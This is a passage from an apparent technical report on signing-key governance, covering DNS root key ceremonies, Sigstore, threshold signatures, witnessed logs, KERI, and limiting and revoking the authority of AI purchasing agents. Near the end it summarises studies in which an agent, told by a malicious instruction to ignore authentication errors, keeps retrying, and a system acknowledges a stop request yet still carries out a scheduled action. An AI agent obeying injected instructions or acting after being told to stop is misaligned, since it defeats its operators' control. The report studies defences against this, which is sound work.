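About four times a year, ICANN staff and outside volunteers meet to use the root key, in what they call a key ceremony. The key is kept in hardware security modules in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires modules that meet the top level of an older US government standard, FIPS 140-2, or level 3 of its successor. A module at the top level of FIPS 140-2 must detect attempts to open it and respond by erasing its keys.

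The volunteers include seven "crypto officers" for each site, any three of whom can activate its modules. They come from separate organisations and have no affiliation with ICANN or with Verisign, which signs the root zone's everyday records with a lesser key. The 2022 edition of IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure*, since revised, calls for at least nine people at a signing.

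| Role | People | What they do or control |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | 1 | Runs the ceremony and has a guard key that every deposit box needs |
| Internal witnesses | 2 | Confirm that everyone followed the procedure; the administrator cannot enter the safe room without one |
| Safe controllers | 2 | One knows the combination of the safe with the modules, the other that of the safe with the deposit boxes |
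| Crypto officers | 3 | Each has the second key to a deposit box that contains a smart card for activating the modules |
| System administrator | 1 | Fixes equipment that fails |

The smart cards stay in the building between ceremonies, so a kidnapper who takes an officer's key still has to get into the safe. IANA publishes the PIN for every card, 11223344, so protection comes from the boxes, safes and locked rooms.

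The signing itself, as CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) describes it, goes as follows.

1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign sends a file listing the public keys it will use in the next quarter.
2. At the ceremony, staff take a module out of its safe and start a laptop from a disc that nobody can write to.
3. The officers fetch their smart cards and activate the module.
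4. The signing program reads Verisign's file and displays its hash as 32 ordinary words, one for each byte.
5. A Verisign representative, whose identity and employment the staff have checked, reads the words aloud from Verisign's own copy. Everybody compares them with the screen.
6. If the words match, the administrator tells the program to sign. Staff then seal the equipment and cards in tamper-evident bags and return them to the safes.

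Everyone at the ceremony follows a script, and witnesses initial each step and note the time. Anyone can watch online. After the ceremony of 12 November 2026, IANA published the annotated script, recordings from three cameras, the laptop's operating system, and logs from the signing program and the module (*Root KSK Ceremony 63*, 2026). In August the staff destroyed two old modules, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) includes a certificate of their destruction.

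Resolvers cannot check how many officers attended a signing, because they receive one ordinary signature whoever was there. If the officers cannot attend in time, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) lets staff drill open the deposit boxes and sign without them. Resolvers therefore rely on the root key's operator to apply the 3-of-7 rule.

### Sigstore and certificate authorities

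Sigstore, a free service for signing software releases, protects its root with a similar number of people but a different design. It uses The Update Framework with a 3-of-5 signature threshold, which each client enforces itself.

Sigstore broadcast its first root ceremony in June 2021. The five keyholders came from companies and universities, and each used a YubiKey, a small plug-in device that signs with a key stored inside it. They worked from their own desks and submitted their signatures through the code-hosting site GitHub, so nobody had to travel and the keys were not all kept in one place. But the keyholders shared a signing program, a website and a brand of device, so a fault in any of these could affect them all, as the altered web page did at Bybit.

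Certificate authorities follow the Baseline Requirements, which they and browser makers agree on in an industry group called the CA/Browser Forum. To create a root key, an authority must follow a written script, use a hardware security module and divide the work so that no one person controls it. An independent auditor must watch the process or a video of it and report whether the authority followed the script. Restoring a backup of the key takes at least two people. For an ordinary root signature, the rules require an authorised person to give the command deliberately.

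A browser cannot detect any of this from a certificate, but its maker reads the audit reports and can remove an authority that fails. So the maker checks the practices once a year on behalf of every user, and the browser enforces the result. A large marketplace could do the same for the roots of agents that buy from its sellers, but a stationery shop could not audit thousands of customers. Audits can also miss weaknesses, as they did at DigiNotar, which had passed its audits before the intruder broke in.

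### When honest signers could not sign

The cryptologists' association, whose 2025 election failed over one lost key, had required all three trustees' keys so that no two trustees could secretly read individual votes or fix the result. According to heise online's *WTF*, the month-long vote was meant to fill seven posts.

Schneier reports that the association decided to repeat the election with a 2-of-3 threshold, and DIGIT adds that the association promised the trustees a written procedure. The new threshold tolerates one lost key, but any two trustees can now cooperate to read votes. Five trustees with a threshold of three would have tolerated two lost keys and still required three trustees to cooperate to read votes, but the association would have had to find two more volunteers.

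The DNS root had a milder failure in February 2020. The day before a ceremony in El Segundo, staff went to replace the lock on a safe and could not open it. In the talk *Root KSK Management in 2020*, Davies (2020), the head of IANA, says that the lock accepted the combination but the bolt did not move. At first the staff did not know whether the mechanism had failed or the controller had made a mistake. A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days, setting off the lock's defences against burglars, as the officers' flights home approached.

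The ceremony took place four days late, and no internet user noticed. The signatures were for April to June, so the staff had about seven weeks to spare. They could also have moved the ceremony to Culpeper, which IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) calls a complete replica. A company that renews its purchasing agent's delegation on the last possible day has no time to absorb a delay.

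Two months later, the pandemic kept the officers themselves away. ICANN had chosen people from around the world so that they could not easily conspire, but Davies said that in such an emergency this dispersal is "basically your worst enemy". One proposal was to use the officers' credentials in their absence. On a mailing list, Myasoedov (2020) objected that this would "shatter confidence" in the whole arrangement.

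During the COVID-19 pandemic, ICANN held a key signing ceremony, with its board's approval, for which four officers sent their credentials to four different staff members in the Los Angeles area. According to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*, only seven people were to be in the secure facility while the officers took part by video. They signed nine months of material instead of three so that nobody would have to meet again that year. ICANN released the signatures one quarter at a time, so it also had to guard the ones it had not yet released.

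Certificate authorities had similar trouble. Sectigo had created a large batch of keys before the pandemic, but it told TechTarget that staff still had to enter locked cages in data centres to use them.

The April ceremony kept the DNS working, but it also showed a limit to how well the officers protect against legal orders. The officers live in many countries, but both sites and the staff who can drill open the boxes are in the United States, so an American court would not need to reach any of the foreign officers. Their main power would be to notice and object, provided the staff told them that a ceremony was taking place.

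### Checking a document on a second device

When Verisign's representative reads the 32 words aloud, everyone can confirm that the file on the laptop is the one Verisign sent, but not that Verisign put the right keys in it. The signing program gives some assurance about the keys by checking that Verisign has the private half of each one and that the file follows on from the previous file.

The purchasing company's directors could combine both kinds of check.

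1. Each director downloads the proposed document on a computer that does not use the company's approval page.
2. Separately written software shows its terms in plain words, along with any changes from the document it replaces.
3. The director compares these terms with the company's recorded decision.
4. If the document adds a key, the director phones the key's owner on a number they already had and asks the owner to read out its hash.
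5. The software computes the hash of the whole document. The director compares it with the hash on the signing device's own screen and signs only if they match.

This works only if the device computes the hash from the data it is about to sign. Otherwise, a compromised approval page could supply the expected hash.

The director also has to compare the whole hash. Many people look only at the first and last few characters. If a director checks only eight hexadecimal characters, an attacker needs to try about 2³², or 4.3 billion, variants of a harmful document to find one that matches. An ordinary computer can do this in minutes by changing an unimportant field. Reading out all 32 words takes the directors less than a minute and makes the attack impractical.

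A signature cannot prove that a director went through these steps, but the company can test how well the steps work by occasionally planting a mistake. A safe mistake to plant is a spending limit of €1,000 where the board approved €10,000, because a director who misses it grants less authority than intended. If the company plants 20 mistakes and the directors catch them all, they could still be missing up to about 14% of such errors, at 95% confidence. A skilled attacker's forgery would probably be harder to spot than a planted mistake.

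### Staffing and rehearsing a cancellation

The activation delay only helps if someone reads each log entry in time to cancel a forged delegation, including at weekends, and enough people with cancellation keys answer when called. Whoever reads the log needs a copy of the company's decisions from a source other than the person who drafts the delegations. Otherwise, a dishonest drafter could supply both the forged delegation and a false decision to justify it.

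If attackers are holding three of the five directors captive, both of the others must sign the cancellation. If each has the earlier illustrative 10% chance of being unreachable, the cancellation fails 19% of the time. If the company's auditor also has a cancellation key, any two of the three people still free can cancel, and the failure rate falls to 2.8%.

A written plan can reveal tight deadlines before an emergency. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) covers the case where staff arrive at a ceremony and find the root key gone. Verisign would have enough signatures for at least 33 days. IANA allows two days to create a new key and at least 30 days' notice for resolvers to adopt it, which leaves one day to spare. A lost key cannot sign its own revocation, so the automatic procedure in RFC 5011 would not work and administrators would have to install the new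 key by hand.

Plans that nobody has tried can have gaps. The facilities' design allowed for an emergency ceremony without enough officers, but Davies says that before the pandemic nobody had clearly defined when one could be held. As a last resort, the root can be recovered from its backups if five of seven other volunteers combine their shares of the key that encrypts the backups. Taylor writes in *Ten Axioms for Digital Identity Design* that, as far as he knows, nobody has used this procedure in a real emergency.

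The company can rehearse cancellation cheaply. An auditor picks a date that the monitor and directors don't know, preferably on a holiday weekend, when the test is hardest. The auditor arranges for the log to include a delegation that lets a test agent spend €1, then measures how long a cancellation takes to reach a test seller.

Regular ceremonies also give participants practice. In discussing the emergency options in 2020, Damas expected the community's representatives to watch closely because they knew the routine and could "spot the difference". A company whose directors sign together once every five years will have nobody with that experience.

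### Replacing signers

When a crypto officer resigns, the old and new officers check the contents of the deposit box together, staff arrange a new lock, and the new officer tests both copies of its key. Resolvers don't have to change anything when an officer is replaced. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists one replacement in October 2024, two in February 2025 and one in November 2025. The officers are volunteers and no contract obliges them to attend, so ICANN depends on their goodwill and on having four more officers than it needs.

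The process for replacing holders of the backup shares is simpler but weaker. A departing holder gives the successor the same share in its sealed bag, and staff check the bag for tampering. Issuing new shares would require all seven holders to meet. If a former holder had copied the share without leaving a mark on the bag, the copy would still work.

The purchasing company can keep five working signers throughout a handover if it publishes the successor's key three days before a director leaves and removes the old key on the director's last day.

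A lost key can go unnoticed for longer than a resignation. The people who hold key shares for the DNS root must prove once a year that they still have them. The company's directors could prove each month that they still have their keys by signing a random number that the auditor chooses, in a format that no seller could mistake for a delegation. If one director has lost a key, three of the others can replace it before anybody loses another.

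### Turning practices into evidence

Some hardware can prove how it stores a key. The manufacturer puts a private attestation key in each device, with a certificate linking that key to the manufacturer. When the device generates a signing key, it can use the attestation key to sign a statement that the new key was created inside the device and cannot be extracted. Sigstore's keyholders published these statements for their YubiKeys, with the serial numbers, so anyone could check that the five keys were in five separate devices.

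A seller's software could require these statements for every key in a root file. The protocol would then enforce the use of secure hardware, and a company with all its keys on a laptop would fail the check. Verifiers currently have to take the "hsm" label in *The Agent Record* on trust, but the same kind of statement could support it.

Attestation does not show who has the devices, so the finance director could keep all five in one drawer. It also requires sellers to trust the manufacturer's key. In 2024 the security firm NinjaLab found a flaw in a chip used in many YubiKeys that let an attacker with physical access extract some private keys, and the devices' attestations remained valid. Five devices of different makes would be safer, but sellers would then need to trust more manufacturers.

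A key that provably cannot leave its device also has no backup. A company with a list of five keys can accept this, because the other directors can replace a lost key. The DNS root depends on one key, so its operators need copies in several modules.

Ceremony records show what happened in front of the cameras but cannot rule out a secret signing at another time. The sealed bags help because participants in the next ceremony can check that the serial numbers match and the seals are intact. Davies says the design is mainly meant to prevent undetected entry, since ICANN can replace a key if it knows about a break-in. If a module also counts its signatures, auditors can compare the count with the number of published documents.

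The company could offer sellers the following evidence about its own practices.

| Practice | Evidence | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Each key is in its own device | Attestations with different serial numbers | Who has the devices, and whether they have a flaw |
| Signers are independent | Names, employers and countries that an auditor has confirmed | Private loyalties, shared suppliers and secret orders |
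| Signers check what they sign | Recordings and results from planted mistakes | Whether they would notice a skilled forgery |
| Every signer still has a key | Monthly signatures on random numbers | Whether somebody else has a copy |
| Somebody reads the log | A signed daily report naming the last entry read | Whether the reader would recognise a forgery |
| Cancellation works in time | Timed rehearsals in the public log | Whether it would work with directors held captive |

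Sellers could go beyond the daily report and refuse a delegation until the monitor has signed a statement that the delegation matches the company's decision. A false delegation would then no longer become active just because everyone was away. But the monitor would in effect become another required signer, whose absence could delay every renewal. To avoid these delays, a company could have a program sign the statement automatically each morning, and sellers would not be able to tell.

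## How do the three safeguards work together, and what gets past them?

The seller can rely only on the data it receives. For the purchasing company's root, it checks for a 3-of-5 signature threshold, a 72-hour activation delay and cosignatures from 7 of 10 witnesses. An attacker who defeats one of these safeguards usually still faces another. The more promising attacks bypass the checks by changing their settings, replacing the seller's software or using authority that the root has already granted.

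### One acceptance rule

To use a root delegation D, the company sends the seller a copy of its log and two checkpoints. Checkpoint A is at least three days old and includes D. Checkpoint B is recent.

```
accept(D, log, A, B, now):
    S  = the settings this seller already trusts
    tA = latest time on 7 cosignatures of A
    tB = earliest time on 7 cosignatures of B

    reject if fewer than 3 of the 5 root keys in S signed D
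    reject if fewer than 7 of the 10 witnesses in S cosigned A, or B
    reject if A does not include D
    reject if tB - tA is less than 72 hours
    reject if tB is in the future, or more than 1 hour before now
    reject if log does not reproduce the top hashes of A and B
    reject if log has a timely cancellation of D with 2 signatures
    reject if log has a valid revocation of D
    otherwise run the ordinary chain checks, starting from D
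```

Witnesses supply both of the times used to measure the 72 hours, so an attacker can't shorten the delay by changing the seller's clock. Subtracting one time from the other also ensures that the witnesses cosigned B after the wait had ended. If seven of the ten witnesses cosigned a checkpoint that contained a cancellation, at least four of them must also be among the seven that cosigned B. An honest witness never goes back to a shorter log, so hiding the cancellation takes four dishonest witnesses, the same number as a split view.

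A cancellation counts as timely unless the company can produce a checkpoint that was cosigned at least 72 hours after A and does not contain the cancellation. Without this limit, two dishonest directors could cancel a delegation months after it became active.

The log needs new cosignatures even when nothing has changed. A developer explained on the Sigsum mailing list that a timestamped cosignature is the witness's claim that, at that moment, it had seen nothing newer from that log. Sigsum's *checkpoint format summary* (2021) warns that basic witnessing shows that a log is append-only, not that a checkpoint is current. A root log with two entries a week would therefore have to ask its witnesses for fresh cosignatures at least once an hour.

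A witness that lies about the time leaves less evidence than one that supports a split view, because a split view leaves two conflicting signed checkpoints that anyone can check. Sigsum's *checkpoint timestamp* (2021) compares the problem to a paper form that two people should sign on the same day. If one forgets and signs two weeks later beside the original date, nobody can prove it afterwards.

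### Six attacks

| Attack | What stops it | What only reveals it | What succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stolen root key | The threshold, since the thief is two signatures short | Nothing, if the thief waits | Nothing yet |
| Three stolen root keys | A cancellation within 72 hours | The log entry | Revoking agents, blocking new decisions, and any false delegation that nobody cancels |
| Three deceived directors | A cancellation, which the deceived directors can help to sign | The log entry | A delegation that also looks right to the monitor |
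| Three coerced directors | A cancellation by the other two | The log entry | A false delegation, if either of the other two is unreachable |
| A dishonest log operator | Witnesses, if the operator alters or splits the history | Gaps where the operator withholds entries | Halting the log, or leaving out a cancellation |
| A seller cut off from fresh data | The one-hour limit on checkpoint B | The seller's own refusals | Stopping the seller's trade with the company |

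A thief with two of the five keys can cancel everything the company publishes. If each key has a 5% chance of being stolen, as in the earlier illustration, and thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least two is 0.023, about twenty times the chance of getting three. Under the combined rule, it is therefore much easier to block what the company publishes than to get a forgery accepted.

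An attacker who steals three directors' keys leaves the same log entry as one who tricks three directors into signing, but the company recovers more easily from the trick. Once the directors see what they signed, all five can cancel it, and the attacker has no key to try again with. Someone who coerces four directors defeats both the threshold and the cancellation, because the fifth cannot cancel alone. The public can still read the entry for three days, and sellers can stop accepting the root.

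Combined attacks are more dangerous. Suppose a thief has three root keys and also controls the log's operator. The operator adds the false delegation and leaves out the directors' cancellation, and witnesses that receive only hashes do not detect this. The directors therefore need a way to reach sellers outside the log. Sellers should honour any properly signed cancellation that arrives before the wait ends, even if it is not in the log.

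The operator could also withhold the false entry from the company's monitor, which would then detect only that an entry was missing. The directors can stop entry 57 without reading it if the rules let them cancel an entry by its position in the log.

An attacker who cuts off a seller's connection can cause an outage but cannot get a stale log past the rule without also controlling the seller's clock. For example, an attacker who sets the clock back to Tuesday can make Tuesday's checkpoint look fresh and use a delegation the company revoked on Wednesday.

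In the earlier example, which allows for a flaw shared by all the signing devices, a thief compromises a 3-of-5 root with probability 0.011. If one false delegation in ten goes uncancelled, the probability that the thief's delegation becomes active is 0.0011, compared with 0.06 for a single key without a delay. This calculation multiplies the two probabilities, which assumes that the failures are independent. If the monitor reads the log through the same compromised web page that deceived the directors, the delay adds almost no protection.

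### Changes to the settings

The rule takes the settings S from the seller's own copy. Suppose a thief with three keys publishes version 8 of the root file, which lists only the thief's keys, sets the delay to zero and names ten witnesses that the thief runs. If sellers judged version 8 by its own rules, they would accept it within seconds. Under version 7's rules, it needs cosignatures from seven of the old witnesses and a 72-hour wait, during which two directors can cancel it.

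Sellers have to protect every setting in this way, because a single unprotected one is enough for an attacker:

- **Witness list.** The thief's own witnesses can backdate their cosignatures by three days.
- **Signatures needed to cancel.** A coercer who holds three directors can raise the number from two to three, one more than the free directors can supply.
- **Maximum age of checkpoint B.** If the limit becomes ten years, a seller can be kept from ever learning of a revocation.

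Restrictions normally apply at once, but changes to the settings need an exception. A thief could lengthen the delay to ten years, which looks like a restriction but would lock the company out of its own root. Sellers should make every change to the settings wait 72 hours, except removing a key.

### First installation and software updates

These protections depend on the seller's first copy of the settings file, which lists the keys and witnesses to trust. An attacker who supplies that copy can fill it with false keys and witnesses, and every later check will pass. The seller can reduce this risk by getting the file's hash from two sources that don't share a supplier, such as the signed contract and a call to a phone number it already had for the company.

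Whoever can update the seller's software can delete the rule. If thousands of sellers use the same verifier program, an attacker who steals the key that signs its updates could do more damage than one who steals any one company's root key. The software's publisher can protect that key with the same three safeguards, but a 72-hour delay on updates would leave sellers exposed to known flaws for three more days. A large seller could instead run two verifiers from different publishers and refuse an order if either rejects it. An attacker would then have to compromise both publishers to get a false order accepted, though a fault in either program could block honest orders.

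### KERI's keys in reserve

*Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI)* (2019) introduced a protocol that combines signature thresholds, key replacement and witnesses. The current version is the *KERI specification* (2026) from Trust over IP, an industry group that develops digital-identity standards. The protocol's main addition to the safeguards covered so far is pre-rotation, which means committing to the next set of keys before anyone needs them.

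The purchasing company could use it as follows.

1. The company creates five signing keys and five rotation keys. Its first log entry lists the public signing keys and only the hashes of the public rotation keys. The entry also sets a threshold for each group and names the witnesses.
2. The hash of that entry becomes the company's identifier. A seller with the correct identifier can check that it has the correct first entry.
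3. The signing keys sign delegations. The rotation keys stay in storage, and outsiders have not seen even their public halves.
4. To replace its keys, the company reveals the public rotation keys, lists the new signing keys and publishes hashes of the next rotation keys.
5. The seller hashes the revealed keys and compares the results with the previous commitment. The signatures must meet both the threshold set earlier for the rotation keys and the threshold for the new signing keys.

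A thief who copies all five signing keys can therefore sign false delegations but cannot replace the list. Under The Update Framework's rules, three stolen keys are enough to do both. When the KERI owner replaces the keys, the new entry can supersede ordinary entries the thief added since the last replacement. Sellers that have already shipped goods don't get them back, and the specification says the owner may still be held responsible for the harm.

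Pre-rotation also helps against a sudden advance in quantum computing. An attacker could derive the private signing keys from the public ones, but couldn't do the same for the rotation keys, because only hashes of their public keys have been published. The company can use its old rotation keys once to approve post-quantum signing keys, and give the old keys a weight of zero for everything else. Using the rotation keys reveals their public keys, so the replacement has to reach the witnesses before an attacker can exploit them.

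Weights also allow finer rules than 3-of-5. If three directors have a weight of 1/2 each and two reserve signers have 1/4 each, any two directors reach the required total of 1, and so does one director with both reserves. A rule can also contain several groups and require each to reach 1. The company could use such a rule to make sellers require an auditor's signature as well as the directors'.

KERI has a stricter setting, in which a set of signers uses new keys, committed to in advance, for every log entry. A thief who copied keys that had already been used could not sign new entries with them. This would be tedious for a busy service but manageable for a root that signs a hundred documents a year.

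The company chooses its witnesses. Unlike the C2SP witnesses, they check the signatures on each entry and keep the entries, so they can supply a record that the company's own server withholds. They sign only the first valid version of an entry that they see, except in the permitted recoveries. Sellers can also choose watchers, which store the first version they receive and look for conflicting ones. Trust over IP's *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI)* (version 1.0) notes that sellers can keep their watchers' identities secret from attackers.

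None of the protocol's validation rules makes a seller wait before honouring a new entry. This matters most if a thief gets enough rotation keys, because the thief can then replace the signing keys, the next rotation keys and the witnesses in a single entry, so the old witnesses provide no protection. If that entry reaches sellers first, they will treat the owner's later replacement as suspicious. Trust over IP acknowledges that such an attack can capture an identity irreversibly. The thief can also end the identity for good by publishing an entry that commits to no further keys.

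A company can reduce this danger by placing its everyday identity beneath a second one that it rarely uses. Every key change in the lower identity then needs an approval in the upper identity's log, so a thief needs keys from both. If the thief gets one false change approved, the company can still use both identities to supersede it, but not once a second false change is approved. The company could also wait 72 hours before giving each approval, but sellers would not check that it had, so the delay would depend on the company following its own procedure.

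KERI also doesn't specify how sellers find the log. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's specification for using KERI with a common format for digital identifiers puts the discovery method outside its scope. If an attacker sends a seller to the wrong place, even perfect copies held by witnesses don't help that seller.

### Fast agents under a slow root

An agent that needs a helper within seconds can't wait out the root key's three-day activation delay. The root key can instead authorise an intermediate key with limited powers and a short life, and that key can authorise agents immediately. The root key's own powers remain unlimited, but using them still involves the delay.

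The limits have to be ones that sellers can enforce separately, because no seller sees the orders that the others receive. Suppose the intermediate key's delegation names 40 sellers and lets each accept up to €2,000 in any 24 hours. The most a thief can spend is

number of sellers × limit per seller × number of 24-hour periods begun

or €80,000 for each period.

| What happens after the theft | How long the key works | Greatest loss |
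|---|---|---|
| The key lasts all year, somebody steals it on 1 July, and nobody notices | 184 days | €14.7 million |
| The key lasts a week, and nobody notices | 7 days | €560,000 |
| The key lasts a week, and a revocation reaches sellers after 25 hours | 25 hours | €160,000 |
| The key lasts a day, and nobody notices | 24 hours | €80,000 |

These are upper limits for a thief who takes the key as soon as it becomes active, or on the date shown. The thief can't extend them by signing long-lasting delegations, because those would fail the narrowing check. The possible loss is twice as large in the 25-hour case as in the 24-hour one because the thief can spend the full allowance at once and again when it renews.

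Short-lived delegations mean more work for the directors. If they met every week and each was unavailable with probability 0.1, the chance of at least one failed meeting in a year would be 0.36. They could instead sign 13 weekly delegations once a quarter, much as the DNS root's operators approve a quarter's worth of everyday keys. But if one server stores all 13 private keys, a thief can take them together and spend up to €7.3 million over the quarter. The company needs to keep each future key somewhere else until its week begins.

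Old orders also become harder to check. If a customer disputes an invoice in December, the seller must show that a key which expired in June was valid when it signed the order. Sigstore's *Timestamps* describes one solution. Sigstore's clients accept a signature whose certificate has since expired if a separate time service shows that it was made while the certificate was valid. The seller then has to trust the time service as well.

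### Heartbeats for running agents

Even a one-day delegation may last too long when an agent starts to misbehave. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, proposes that an agent continually prove its parent still supports it. The parent signs a short message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals. The agent must attach a recent heartbeat whenever it identifies itself, and the seller checks it using the parent's public key and a local clock. The parent withdraws the agent's authority by no longer sending heartbeats.

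If heartbeats come every Δ seconds, sellers accept them for W seconds, and clocks differ by at most ε seconds, the agent loses access within

W + Δ + ε

seconds. With W = 30 and Δ = 10, that is 40 seconds plus the clock error. Deochake measured 39.2 seconds. An access token under OAuth 2.0, a widely used login standard, often lasts an hour.

In a test with five working agents, the experimenters stopped the parent and counted the others' tool calls. With one-hour tokens, the agents made 175 more calls in 44.7 seconds and could have continued until the tokens expired. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. In another test, a malicious instruction told an agent to ignore authentication errors. The agent kept trying, but all ten attempts failed once its last heartbeat had expired.

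The printed verification algorithm needs a check for heartbeats dated in the future, because it rejects only those that are too old. The prototype rejects both. The parent's optional shutdown message is a heartbeat with the highest possible time number, so a programmer who followed the printed version literally could write code that treats that message as permanently fresh.

Heartbeats shorten only the time between the decision to stop an agent and its loss of access. If the company takes 24 hours to notice a problem, replacing one-hour tokens with heartbeats cuts the total exposure by about 4%. If software detects the problem within a minute, the total falls from 61 minutes to 100 seconds.

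Heartbeats also don't help against a thief who has the parent's heartbeat key, because the thief can keep sending them. Sellers must then learn through the network that the key is no longer valid. Deochake excludes theft of the root from the threat model. A root with human signers could not send heartbeats, because three directors would each have to sign more than three million times a year. Heartbeats suit the automated intermediate key. The root sets that key's limits and can revoke its public key.

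An attacker who blocks heartbeats for about 40 seconds stops honest agents as well. Ordinary network faults cause less trouble. In a simulation that randomly dropped 10% of heartbeats, sellers wrongly refused 0.15% of honest attempts.

### Work that a seller has already accepted

Revoking an agent's authority may not stop work the agent has already started. Suppose the purchasing agent sets up a weekly paper delivery and the company revokes its authority on Tuesday. The seller's scheduling program may send the next delivery on Friday without checking the agent's delegation again.

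*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a way to close such paths. The company first records a cut, which retires the root's current grant of authority and prevents anyone from issuing more under it. Each seller then installs a fence, a check immediately before an action becomes final. The seller then refuses any action that depends on the retired authority, even if it entered the queue earlier. The seller also accounts for anything it accepted before the fence, and the company matches records of messages that were still travelling between systems.

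The protocol does not cut off work that has another valid basis. If a subsidiary had separately authorised the same delivery, the delivery could continue after a new decision based only on the subsidiary's authority.

Zhu and Wang tested 17 cases on a local system. When they only asked the agent to stop, the system acknowledged the request but still carried out the scheduled action in both runs. The action also went through in the one run with a cut but no fence. It failed in both runs with a cut and a fence, and in two more runs where a program restarted or worked from old data. All 17 cases ended as expected, and a separate checker rejected 44 deliberately altered records.

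The comparison is useful because the scheduled action was the same and only the controls differed. It doesn't show how often real sellers would install fences correctly, since no outside service took part. If a seller gives no usable answer, the result stays "indeterminate" however long the company waits. So a company with hundreds of sellers might never confirm that all its old authority is gone. The protocol also can't recall paper that the seller has already shipped.

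### When the seller is offline

*tlog witness*, a copy of the C2SP witness specification, gives offline checking as one purpose of cosigned proofs. But an offline seller can't learn of a revocation published since it last connected.

The activation delay removes part of this conflict. Cancellations count only during the 72 hours, so one properly cosigned checkpoint from after the wait can rule them out permanently. A ship's supply store could fetch that checkpoint in port and never have to check that delegation for cancellation again. But revocations can arrive at any time, so if the store accepts checkpoints up to two weeks old, it may honour a revoked delegation for two weeks.

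Heartbeats don't avoid the problem. Deochake writes that "no credential system can revoke a possessed key without a communication channel". The store can check heartbeats offline, but an agent on the same ship still has to receive them from its parent. The parent could prepare two weeks of heartbeats before departure, but a thief who took them could then use them for the whole voyage.

The store can limit its loss by accepting older checkpoints only for small orders. If it requires a checkpoint no more than an hour old for large purchases and otherwise accepts orders totalling up to €200 a day, a delegation that the company revokes just after departure can cost it at most €2,800 on a two-week voyage.
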